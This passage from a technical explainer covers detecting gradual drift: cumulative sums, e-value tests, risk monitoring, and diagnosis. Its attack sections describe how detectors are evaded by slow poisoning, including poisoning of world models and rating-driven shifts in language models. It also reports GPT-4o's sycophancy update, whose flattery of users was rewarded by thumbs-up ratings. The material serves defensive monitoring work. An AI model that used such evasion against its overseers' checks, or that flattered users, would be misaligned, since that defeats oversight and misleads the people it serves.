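which is 7.65 for *j* = 17 and 8.55 for *j* = 18. The alarm therefore comes in week 5 + 18 = 23. Noise makes the actual week vary, but the sum cannot fall below zero, so noise brings the alarm forward more often than it delays it. At least half of such sums would cross the limit by week 23.

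The threshold takes a median of about 31 weeks to trigger, and only because noise pushes the gap to 3 early. The average gap does not reach 3 until week 60. Without noise, the weighted average crosses its limit in week 21, which is too close to the cumulative sum's result to show which method is faster in practice.

Even with a three-week wait for laboratory results, any of these rules would warn the owner well before week 60. The choice matters more when drift is slower. At 0.01 a week, the cumulative sum would cross its limit in week 65 if there were no noise, whereas the threshold takes a median of about 94 weeks to raise an alarm. The threshold is better for sudden faults. If the gap jumps by 3 units, the threshold has a 50% chance of raising an alarm in the first week, while the cumulative sum grows by about 2.75 a week and typically takes three weeks. Many operators would want both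 rules, with slightly higher limits to offset the extra false alarms.

### Keep the baseline fixed

A common mistake is to compare each gap with the recent past. Suppose the owner subtracts the average of the previous four weeks' gaps. Without noise, the result is

$$0.05t - 0.05\,\frac{(t-1)+(t-2)+(t-3)+(t-4)}{4} = 0.05 \times 2.5 = 0.125.$$

The difference is 0.125 every week, whether the sensors read 1 unit too high or 20. It is below the cumulative sum's allowance of 0.25, so the sum keeps returning to zero. A three-standard-deviation threshold does little better. Subtracting a noisy average raises the noise to 1.12 units and the threshold to 3.35. The drift then shortens the average time between alarms from 740 weeks to about 515, by which time the sensors would read 26 units too high.

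A longer moving baseline only postpones the problem. With the previous 52 weeks as the baseline, the difference grows for a year and then stays at 1.3 units. That is large enough to detect, but drift a tenth as fast would level off at 0.13. Anyone who changes a system slowly on purpose can exploit the same weakness.

The baseline should come from a period when good evidence showed the system was accurate, and it should stay the same until someone deliberately replaces it. After a recalibration, for example, the owner can measure a new baseline and record both the old and new values. If software automatically updates the baseline after every month without an alarm, the drift gradually becomes part of the baseline.

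A fixed baseline must also be precise, because any error in it shifts every later gap. A baseline averaged from 25 weekly gaps has a standard error of 0.2. If the baseline is 0.2 too low, every gap looks 0.2 too high, and the effective allowance falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The same approximation then gives a false alarm about every 117 weeks instead of every 740. If the baseline is 0.2 too high, false alarms become very rare, but the alarm for real drift comes in week 27 instead of week 23.

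### Tests that stay valid however often people look

A cumulative sum eventually gives a false alarm, however high its limit. When an alarm is very disruptive, perhaps because it takes a medical system out of use, the operator may want to bound the chance of ever having a false one. *Anytime-valid* tests provide such a bound.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the idea as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new result at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Without drift, the bettor does not gain on average, so a large total is evidence of drift. The total is called an *e-value*, or an *e-process* when the bettor updates it after every observation. If there is no drift, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, no matter how often people look or when they stop. For a 5% limit on the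 chance of a false alarm, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 20.

For the air sensors, one fair bet multiplies the total each week by

$$e^{0.5 g_t - 0.125} = e^{0.5(g_t - 0.25)}.$$

This factor averages exactly 1 when the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its logarithm is half of what the cumulative sum adds each week. The cumulative sum restarts from zero whenever it would become negative, but the bettor has to carry the losses.

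Those losses delay detection. If the drift starts immediately and there is no noise, the total passes 20 in week 21, as fast as the other rules. But over 100 accurate weeks, the logarithm of the total typically falls by 12.5, so the bettor loses nearly the whole stake. Drift that starts after those weeks takes about 40 weeks to detect, compared with about 23 for the cumulative sum.

One compromise is to place a new stake of 1 every week and add up all the running totals. Recent stakes have not had time to shrink, and raising an alarm when the sum reaches 740 guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 740 weeks. However, this method no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm. The size of the bet also matters, since a bet designed for a large error loses money on a small one. The bettor can divide the stake among bets of different sizes, because an average of several e-values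 is itself an e-value, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes.

Ackerman and colleagues handle repeated checks differently, with a change-point method. After each observation, the method compares the data before and after every possible split point and finds the split with the largest difference. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a limit, which rises over time to keep the chance of a false alarm at each step constant. The method also estimates when the drift began. Ackerman and colleagues applied it to a classifier's confidence, which is an internal check, but the same calculation works on gaps.

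### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas apply anytime-valid methods to a model's *risk*, its average loss under some measure of error. They argue that an alarm should ignore changes in the data that do not make the model much worse. Dolin and colleagues similarly propose that in medicine, one should test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance based on clinical needs.

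The method calculates a lower bound on the average risk since deployment and an upper bound on the original risk. It raises an alarm when

$$\text{lower bound on current average} > \text{upper bound on original risk} + \text{tolerance}.$$

Comparing against the original risk avoids the moving-baseline error because that baseline is fixed. The bounds hold at every step simultaneously. They require only losses within a known range and a fresh random sample of labelled cases, so the errors need not be normally distributed.

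*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds unlabelled cases to this method. A second model predicts their labels, and the few true labels are used to correct the average error in those predictions. At each step, the researchers used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

In one test, the images that a classifier received gradually became noisier, and its average risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version with only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a similar test with a different measure of error, the classifier itself supplied the guessed labels, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

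In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its risk exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with unlabelled cases and 530 without them. The alarm came earlier with a better second model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small model.

Using the unlabelled cases shortened the delay after the crossing only modestly, by about 20% in the image test and 12% in the language test. The default settings allowed a total false-alarm chance of 25%, and a stricter limit would slow detection. In a separate test of the language model with no harmful change, false alarms stayed below a 15% target.

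Averaging the risk since deployment further delays detection when drift starts late. If the air sensors are accurate for 100 weeks and then drift for 40, their current gap is 2 units, but the average over all 140 weeks is only 0.3. The average is useful for judging whether a system has done badly overall, but a cumulative sum or a method that restarts is better for detecting whether it is getting worse now. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives one such method, whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

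Predictions can also be combined with betting for more than average risk. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) proves that any method based on e-values, including methods for finding the time of a change, has a version that uses predictions for unlabelled cases.

### Late results

If reference results arrive three weeks late, the cumulative sum in the example raises its alarm in week 26 instead of week 23. By then the sensors read 1.3 units too high, compared with 1.15 in week 23. A delay like this does not cause false alarms.

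False alarms occur when bad results arrive sooner than good ones. Suppose 10% of patients have a complication within 90 days. A hospital records each complication at once but must wait 90 days to confirm that a patient had none. Among last month's patients, every confirmed outcome is then a complication, and the apparent rate is 100%. Waiting until every patient in a group has reached 90 days before adding the group to the chart prevents this error. Similarly, for figures that are revised after publication, such as the CDC's flu reports, the operator should always use values taken the same length of time after the period they describe.

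Overlapping forecasts also affect the betting method. If an economist forecasts inflation a year ahead every month, eleven more forecasts go out before the first result arrives. Each bet is therefore placed before the outcomes of recent bets are known, and one surprise affects many results. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the monthly factors no longer gives an anytime-valid test. It describes two corrections, one that changes the stopping rule and another that multiplies each factor by a further term.

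### Seasons

Many gaps have a yearly cycle. A light-scattering sensor may read higher in damp winters, and the error in Google Flu Trends also varied with the seasons. If the average gap swings between −1 and +1 over the year, a cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.25 reaches about 10.6 each year even without noise or drift, which would set off a false alarm. A swing of half that size brings the sum only to about 2.8, but it then takes less noise to set off a false alarm than if there were no cycle.

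The best remedy is to measure a separate baseline for each part of the year before monitoring begins. One year of data is barely enough for monthly baselines, because an average of four or five weekly gaps has a standard error of nearly 0.5. Fitting one smooth yearly curve to all 52 weeks reduces that error considerably.

Comparing each week with the same week last year removes seasonal effects, but the baseline moves forward each year, so steady drift produces a constant difference. Drift of 0.05 units a week would produce a difference of 2.6 units, which is easy to detect, but drift of 0.005 units a week would produce only 0.26. If the first accurate year is kept as the baseline, the difference continues to grow.

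### Errors that persist from week to week

The calculations so far assume that noise is independent from week to week. Real noise often persists, for example because damp weather lasts several weeks or the same technician handles every filter for a month.

Suppose half of each week's noise carries over to the next. The noise in a single gap still has a standard deviation of 1, but the variance of a sum over many weeks is three times what it would be with independent noise:

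$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 3.$$

The cumulative sum's false-alarm interval then falls from 740 weeks to on the order of 100. This affects the simple threshold much less, because each gap still has the same chance of crossing it, although its alarms tend to cluster. The required number of measurements triples, so detecting a change of half a standard deviation takes about 95 weekly comparisons instead of 32.

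An operator can estimate the persistence from the gaps in the baseline period, then multiply both *k* and *h* by √3, or about 1.73. The alarm in the example would then come in about week 32. The operator can also space the measurements further apart, so that fewer of them repeat the same noise. Prediction-powered methods and betting methods still need this adjustment. Chen and colleagues note that most of the theory behind prediction-powered inference assumes independent cases, and the weekly bet on the air sensors is fair only if the previous weeks do not help to predict the next gap.

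### Many groups at once

Dolin and colleagues warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. If a group makes up 10% of cases and its gap grows by 0.05 a week, the overall gap grows by only 0.005 a week. Charting each group separately solves this, but every chart adds false alarms. If 20 independent charts each give a false alarm once every 740 weeks on average, together they give one about every 37 weeks.

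To restore an overall interval of 740 weeks between false alarms, each chart needs an interval of 14,800 weeks. For the cumulative sum, this requires raising the limit from 8 to about 13.9, which delays the alarm from week 23 to week 29 if the noise stays the same.

Each group's gap is probably noisier than the overall gap, because each group has fewer measurements. If the overall weekly gap is an average across 20 equal groups and has noise of 1 unit, each group's gap has noise of √20, or about 4.5 units. A cumulative sum scaled to that noise would take about 72 weeks to detect the drift, and by then the group's error would be 3.6 units. The operator should therefore choose a few important groups in advance and take extra measurements in them.

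E-values make it simple to adjust for many groups. The operator runs one bet per group and raises an alarm when the average of their totals reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm below 5% even if the groups' errors are related. With 20 groups, a single drifting group's total must reach about 400 if the other totals have fallen to near zero. Without noise, and with drift from the start, that takes 27 weeks instead of 21. This alarm applies to the set of groups as a whole. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) covers how to decide which members of a fixed set have changed while limiting the chance of wrongly naming any of them.

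Model predictions can also help where a group has few labels. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average outcome for cases with particular characteristics by giving more weight to similar cases and using the labels available for those cases to correct the predictions. The confidence interval remains valid even if the predictions are poor. But the method still needs labelled cases close to the group, so it cannot replace measurements in a group that nobody has sampled.

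## When someone moves the system slowly on purpose

Someone who tampers with a system can choose the size, direction and timing of the error. Sudden large changes set off alarms, so a careful attacker makes small ones. This works best against a detector that keeps relearning what is normal from recent data, because every small change it accepts becomes part of the standard for judging the next.

The four-week moving baseline for the air sensors has this weakness even when the error grows ten times as fast as in the last example. If someone tampers with the sensors so that their readings rise by 0.5 unit a week, a three-standard-deviation threshold gives an alarm only about once every 33 weeks, and by then the sensors read nearly 17 units too high. With a fixed baseline and no noise, the cumulative sum would cross its limit in week 6, when the error is 3 units.

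### Poisoning a traffic detector

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied *poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of training data, in a detector for internet backbone traffic. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that explain most of the normal variation across the network's links, and flagged any measurement that those patterns explained badly. Each week it relearned the patterns from the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged.

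The attacker in the study wanted to hide a later denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. The attacker first sent extra traffic along the same route, so that the detector learned to treat large variations there as normal. On data from Abilene, a research network with 12 hubs, the detector normally missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After a week of extra traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%.

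Gradual poisoning was also effective. When the load on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. With the slower increases, it rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic. It rejected more of the 15% increase at first, but after a month the poisoned model was just as permissive. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already reported that using more principal components did not help.

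The tests of gradual poisoning used simulated traffic, in which normal behaviour stayed the same from week to week. The researchers had six months of real data, but the traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently. A detector trained once on clean data and never retrained would have been safe from this attack in the simulation, but it would soon have gone out of date on the real network.

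The proposed defence changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary principal component analysis finds directions with high variance, but a few extreme values can inflate the variance. The robust version uses the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance from the median. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If someone changes the 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to 13.7, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the robust detector, and that it performed about as well as the original on clean data.

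Robust estimation limits the influence of a few extreme values, but it cannot correct a small shift in most of the data. Similarly, the spread in the wall sensors' readings does not reveal an offset they share.

### Frog-boiling in network coordinates

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, first presented in 2009, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues tested gradual manipulation of *network coordinates*. These give every computer in a network a position, so that the distance between two computers predicts how long a message takes to go from one to the other and back. Each computer adjusts its position after contacting others and receiving theirs. The attackers reported slightly wrong positions and kept moving them in the same direction.

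The researchers tested three defences. The first two in the table are statistical filters, and in the last, seven other computers check each reported position.

| Defence | Share of attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that learns from past updates | 11% | Median prediction error rose from 12% to 25% |
| Filter with settings from trusted computers | 20% | Median error did not change, but the network split into two groups |
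| Majority vote among seven witnesses | 15% | The network split, and no false position failed the check |

The filter in the first row stopped attackers who moved their positions by 250 milliseconds at a time, but steps of 2 milliseconds began to have an effect after about four hours. The filter gave no overall protection, because a cruder attack with random positions had raised the median error to only 23% on a network with no filter.

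Trusted computers did not prevent the split because they supplied only the filter's settings. Each ordinary computer still used those settings to check reports from untrusted computers, and small false steps passed the filter. The result also shows that a median can hide serious damage. By the end of that test, computers were on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of their own.

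Chan-Tin and colleagues argue that the problem is general. A network coordinate system has to accept some changes, and it has to base the acceptable range on recent history because network conditions vary. An attacker who can influence that history can therefore move the range.

### Satellite navigation and inertial sensors

False radio signals can mislead a satellite-navigation receiver in a similar way, by first agreeing with its true position and then slowly diverging from it. Inertial sensors are a useful check because they measure motion without radio. If the satellite position jumps by 500 metres in a second and the accelerometers register nothing, the jump is false.

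Inertial sensors are much less useful against a slow pull, because their own errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has an unknown bias of *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2.$$

With a bias of 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres after ten, so the same 500-metre shift could go unnoticed if it took ten minutes. The navigator can limit the damage by regularly confirming the position by some other means, such as a radar fix on a known landmark. If this is done every minute, a pull that stays within the inertial error can move the vehicle's estimated position by only about 18 metres between fixes.

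When navigation software uses satellite positions to estimate the accelerometer's bias, an attacker who slowly shifts those positions can also distort the bias estimate, and with it the inertial reference. One remedy is to run a second inertial calculation that uses the last bias estimate from a trusted period and takes no satellite corrections.

### Models that keep learning

A model that developers regularly update with new data has the same weakness as the traffic detector. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested an attack on *world models*, which predict the results of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. The attacker altered a limited share of the recorded outcomes used for fine-tuning. The agents then performed much worse at simulated control tasks, although the model's prediction errors on the altered records stayed close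 to normal.

The attack in that study evaded several defences, including a cumulative-sum test on the training records. A cumulative sum of gaps from an external reference might still detect such an attack, because it would measure the updated model's error, whereas the test only checked for unusual training records. The main experiments also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, and the defences did not adapt to the attack. The attack relied on keeping the alterations small, not on spreading them over many updates.

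Drift detection can also determine which data are used for retraining. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers a malware classifier with a separate drift detector. An analyst examines and labels the files that the detector ranks as most unlike the old data, and these files are then added to the training set for both models. An attacker who can make files look new can therefore influence what both models learn, and the analyst's labels are an important safeguard.

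Attackers might also shift a model's behaviour through user ratings. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that they could repeatedly prompt a language model to give biased or harmful answers and then rate those answers highly. If the developer trains on the ratings, the model could gradually change without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. This is a warning rather than an experimental result. The developer could check for such a shift by having experts rate the model's answers to a private set of questions.

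### Limit how far new data can move the system

How far an attacker can move a detector depends on how much of its training data they control. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on poisoning for detectors that compare new data with a centre learned from earlier data.

A simplified calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose a detector accepts any value within a distance *r* of its centre, then moves the centre to the average of the values it accepted. Honest values stay at zero, and a fraction *p* of the values come from an attacker who stays just inside the limit. The centre *c* settles where

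$$c = p(c+r), \qquad c = \frac{pr}{1-p}.$$

If *r* is 3 units, an attacker with 10% of the data can move the centre by 0.33 units, and one with 30% by 1.3 units. An attacker with more than half can move the centre so far that the detector starts to reject the honest values, and then nothing limits the shift. Attackers with much smaller shares did lasting damage to the network coordinates, probably because honest computers adjusted their own positions and passed the error on.

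Operators can also limit the size of each update, but this does not limit the total change. If weekly retraining can move the sensors' calibration by at most 0.1 unit each time, the calibration can still move by 5.2 units in a year. Operators should set a second limit, perhaps 1 unit, on the total change since someone last checked the calibration against the reference.

Both limits delay legitimate corrections. If the sensors need a correction of 3 units, the weekly limit spreads it over 30 weeks, and the total limit stops it at 1 unit until someone checks. A fixed baseline has a similar drawback, because a person has to approve a new one after every real change.

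### Keep the reference out of reach

A fixed baseline does not help if the attacker can alter the reference. For the air sensors, different people should handle the filters and the calibration, and the software that updates the calibration should not be able to change the filter records. The owner should store the baseline with those records, because an attacker could also hide an error by changing the baseline.

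The timing of the measurements should be unpredictable too. If the filter sampler always runs on Mondays, someone who knows this can leave the sensors alone on Mondays and keep the gap near zero. Suppose instead that the owner picks one day a week at random, someone tampers with the sensors on one day in five, and a single measurement on such a day reveals it. The chance of missing the tampering for ten weeks is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and for 20 weeks about 1%. Random visits are less convenient for staff, and they work only if nobody can learn the date in advance.

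### How much bias an alarm allows

With a trustworthy reference, the cumulative sum gives a limit on manipulation that does not depend on the attacker's method. Each week the sum rises by the gap minus the allowance *k*, and resetting it to zero can only make it larger. If it has not passed its limit *h* after *T* weeks, the measured gaps must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T}{T} \le k + \frac{h}{T}.$$

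With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8, the average gap over a year without an alarm is at most 0.25 + 8/52, or 0.40 units. The average true error could be somewhat larger, because noise of 1 unit a week gives the yearly average a standard error of 0.14. The limit applies only to the average, so one week could have a much larger error, which a simple threshold on each week's gap can detect.

Over a longer period, the limit approaches *k*. A steady bias below 0.25 standard deviations does not push the sum towards an alarm. Noise still causes occasional alarms, and these become more frequent as the bias grows. The table gives the average number of weeks to an alarm, using the same approximation as before.

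| Steady bias (standard deviations) | *k* = 0.25, *h* = 8 | *k* = 0.1, *h* = 8 | *k* = 0.1, *h* = 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 740 | 170 | 740 |
| 0.1 | 264 | 84 | 215 |
| 0.2 | 117 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 20 | 34 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 16 |

The defender should set *k* no higher than the largest bias that would be tolerable indefinitely. If a permanent bias of 0.2 would cause harm, a *k* of 0.25 is too large. Lowering *k* to 0.1 cuts the average time to detect that bias from 117 weeks to 50, but false alarms become more than four times as frequent. Raising *h* to 13.5 restores the old false-alarm interval but loses most of the benefit and delays detection of larger errors.

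Taking more reference measurements avoids this trade-off but costs more. With four independent filter measurements a week instead of one, the noise in the weekly average halves, so a bias of 0.25 units becomes 0.5 standard deviations. With *k* and *h* still at 0.25 and 8 standard deviations, the average time to detect the bias falls from 84 weeks to 29, and the false-alarm interval stays at 740 weeks.

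## Work out what drifted, and respond

An alarm shows that the gap between a system and its reference has grown, but not which of the two drifted. When the cumulative sum for the air sensors triggers an alarm in week 23, the sensors read about 1.15 units above the filter sampler. The sensors may have aged, or the sampler's flow meter may be faulty. If the true concentration is 10 units and the meter overstates the volume of air by 13%, the sampler reports 8.85, and accurate sensors show the same gap. If the owner then adjusts the sensors to match the sampler, they will read too low, and comparing the two will no longer reveal the error.

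### A procedure for finding the cause

The following order puts the quick and cheap checks first.

1. **Check the data path.** Follow a few cases by hand from the raw measurement to the recorded gap. Look for changed units, shifted time stamps, missing days, new software filters, and estimates paired with the wrong reference value.
2. **Rerun stored old cases through the current system.** Raw inputs from the baseline period should give the same outputs as before. Send them along the route that live cases take, because a test copy of the system may have different settings.
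3. **Compare the reference with a second reference.** Look for a change in the difference between them. The second reference should work differently from both the system and the first reference.
4. **Find when and where the gap began.** Compare the starting date with the record of updates, repairs and staff changes. Then split the gap by site, device, software version and type of case.
5. **Decide what to do, or what to measure next.** If two explanations still fit, choose a measurement for which they predict different results.

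A stored signal tests the software that converts it, but not the sensor. The owner of the air sensors can test them directly by giving them filtered air, for which they should read zero. This test finds an offset, but finding an error in scale requires air with a known concentration of particles.

Checking a language model for drift also requires statistics, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose a developer reruns 500 stored questions and finds that 20 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The net loss is 12 answers, or 2.4 percentage points. If the model had not changed, each of the 28 switches would have been equally likely to go either way, so the net loss would have a standard error of √28, or about 5.3 answers. A loss of 12 is 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a change.

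The alarm gives only a rough date for the start of the drift. In the air-sensor example, the cumulative sum stays at zero until week 5, although the drift began in week 0. For gradual drift, fitting a line to the gaps and finding where it crosses the baseline gives a better estimate. Searching for a subgroup that drifted can produce false alarms. If an operator tests 20 independent groups with a 5% false-alarm rate each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have drifted even if nothing has changed, so the operator should check any such group on new cases.

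| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Stored old cases now score differently | The system changed, through an update, a setting or its hardware | Whether the previous version still gives the old results |
| Old cases score as before, but new ones are worse | The inputs or the world changed | The instruments that supply the inputs, then the error within each type of case |
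| Two references that used to agree now differ | A reference changed | Each reference against a standard |
| Raw values look right, but the recorded gap is wrong | The data path changed | A few gaps calculated by hand |
| Only one site, device or group of users has a gap | Something specific to that group changed | New cases from the same group |

If a system does worse only on new cases, the error rate within each type of case helps to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and truth. In the earlier example, a system was wrong in 5% of ordinary cases and 30% of high-risk ones. If the high-risk share rises from 5% to 25%, the overall error rate rises from 6.25% to 11.25%, even though accuracy within each group has not changed. If the error rate within a group rises instead, the relation between inputs and truth may have changed, or the group may contain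 a new kind of case.

These patterns can also occur together. More than one thing may have changed, and fixing the first cause may leave part of the gap.

### A replaced sensor that looks like a failing model

*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a sensor offset could easily be mistaken for a fault in the model. A deployed model's error rate rises gradually after someone replaces a sensor. The errors persist and follow a pattern, which suggests that the model no longer suits its task. But recalibration shows that the new sensor has a constant offset, and removing the offset restores the old pattern of errors without any change to the model.

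A constant offset in one sensor would normally make the error jump rather than rise gradually. But if technicians replaced the sensors in a large network one site at a time, the average error would grow slowly.

Retraining would have appeared to work here, because the model could have learned to subtract the offset. The retrained model would then have been wrong at every site that still had an old sensor, and wrong everywhere once someone repaired the new ones. Running both sensors side by side would have revealed the fault quickly, but stored old cases would not have, since their inputs came from the old sensor.

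Alongside this example, Raynal and colleagues describe a classifier that is 95% accurate overall but keeps failing on one small subgroup. The cause could be bad labels, a change in the inputs, a missing variable or a real weakness in the model. They recommend checking the labels independently and measuring the missing variable before concluding that the model is at fault. They also accept "not determined" as a legitimate result when the data fit several explanations. They have not yet tested their framework on real systems.

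### The sea-level satellite and the tide gauges

Satellites have measured global mean sea level since late 1992. A radar altimeter measures the distance down to the water, and combining that distance with the satellite's known orbit gives the water's height relative to the Earth as a whole. The first satellite in the main series, TOPEX/Poseidon, carried an altimeter called TOPEX with two sets of electronics, side A and side B. Side A deteriorated, so operators switched to side B in February 1999. Jason-1 and Jason-2 later continued the record.

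Tide gauges offer an external reference, but they measure the sea relative to the land they stand on. As Watson (2014), in *Assessing Satellite era GMSL*, explains, the difference between a gauge and an altimeter contains land movement, altimeter drift and leftover tides. The gap therefore has to include a correction for the land:

gap = satellite height − (gauge reading + upward land movement).

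Suppose the satellite altimeter shows the sea rising by 3.5 millimetres a year and a tide gauge shows 3.0, but the land under the gauge is sinking by 1.0. The sea is really rising by 2.0 millimetres a year, so the altimeter is drifting upward by 1.5. Without the land correction, the drift would appear to be only 0.5.

In *Unabated global mean sea-level rise over the satellite altimeter era*, Watson, White and colleagues (2015) made this comparison with 90 to 101 gauges for each instrument. They measured land movement with GPS receivers within 100 kilometres of a gauge. For gauges with no receiver that close, they used models of how land responds to past and present ice loss. They excluded gauges on land that had moved unevenly or that an earthquake might have shifted by 2 millimetres or more. The table gives their estimates of drift in millimetres a year, with one standard error.

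| Instrument | All gauges | Only gauges with GPS nearby |
|---|---|---|
| TOPEX side A | +1.49 ± 0.49 | +1.87 ± 0.55 |
| TOPEX side B | +0.93 ± 0.92 | +1.08 ± 1.09 |
| Jason-1 | +0.42 ± 0.41 | +0.72 ± 0.46 |
| Jason-2 | −0.02 ± 0.44 | +0.43 ± 0.50 |

Only side A had clearly drifted. Correcting all four instruments lowered the estimated average sea-level rise since 1993 from 3.2 to 2.6 millimetres a year, or to 2.9 if the correction for land movement came from models alone.

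The correction also removed an apparent slowdown in sea level rise. The early satellite data had overstated the rise, so later years seemed slower by comparison. Carbon Brief's *Ice sheet melt is driving acceleration in sea level rise, study suggests* describes an earlier study, without these corrections, in which the yearly rise appeared to be shrinking by about 0.06 millimetres each year. After the correction, Watson and colleagues found that it was growing by 0.041 ± 0.058 millimetres each year, which is too uncertain to distinguish from a steady rise.

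The estimated drift depended heavily on correcting the reference for land movement. When Watson and colleagues treated all the satellites as one record and ignored land movement, they estimated a drift of 0.05 ± 0.24 millimetres a year, so the record looked sound. The estimate was 0.38 ± 0.23 when they corrected for land movement using models and 0.70 ± 0.22 when they used GPS.

Another satellite, ERS-2, provided a check that did not depend on the gauges. Its data for 1995 to 2003 gave a rise of 2.5 to 2.7 millimetres a year, compared with 3.99 from the uncorrected main record and 2.8 from the corrected one. Gauges on islands and on continents gave similar drifts for side A, so a problem with one kind of coast was unlikely. An error in the global coordinate system shared by the GPS positions and the satellite orbits could still affect both, so Watson and colleagues added 0.25 millimetres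 a year to the uncertainty, combining it with the other terms as independent errors.

Finding the drift did not immediately reveal its cause. In slides titled *Further understanding the global mean sea level record over the satellite era*, Watson (2017) repeats the team's conclusion that they could not definitively attribute it to one factor. In *On the “Cal-Mode” Correction to TOPEX Satellite Altimetry*, Beckley, Callahan and colleagues (2017) suggested that the probable cause was a correction from the altimeter's internal calibration. Changes in the instrument's response had made that correction unreliable, so applying it had probably introduced the error. Beckley and colleagues described the error as U-shaped, within about 5 millimetres either way. This broadly fits a more detailed calculation by Watson and colleagues, in which the altimeter's side A drifted downward for about two years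 and then upward.

The problem remained after a complete reprocessing of the TOPEX data, released in 2023. Quet and Prandi (2026), in *Assessment of TOPEX GDR-F sea level stability for L2P vDT2024*, found a drift of about 2.5 millimetres a year between January 1993 and April 1996, or roughly 8 millimetres in total. The drift showed up in comparisons with two overlapping networks of tide gauges and with Poseidon, a second altimeter on the same satellite that operated about a tenth of the time. A separate analysis, which added up the known contributions to sea-level rise, also supported this finding.

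Quet and Prandi took two precautions to keep these sources independent. The standard data product had adjusted Poseidon's measurements to match TOPEX, so they removed that adjustment before comparing the two. The gauges would have given a similar correction to TOPEX for those years, but Quet and Prandi used Poseidon instead so that they could test the result against the gauges. The corrected data agreed better with the gauges.

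### Cases from AI companies

The language model developers OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own explanations of faults that their usual tests missed. Most of these faults came from sudden changes rather than slow drift, but they are still useful examples of diagnosis because complaints from outside the tests often arrived before anyone knew the cause.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

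The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training reward. A model that learned to please people could therefore score well in both training and the trial. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured excessive agreement. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after completing the release. The next day it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding tests for this behaviour and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

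Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which degraded some answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two faults sometimes inserted wrong characters or dropped the most probable next word.

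Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. If Claude normally answered 90% of test questions correctly but got every misrouted one wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower its accuracy by only 0.72 percentage points. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that drop takes about 13,600 labelled answers. Testing each group of servers separately would reveal such a complete failure with a handful of questions, though the real decline was subtler.

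The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different users. Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other changes and developed more sensitive evaluations. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live systems, where a routing fault can show up. The model was not the cause, so retraining it would not have helped.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

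- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
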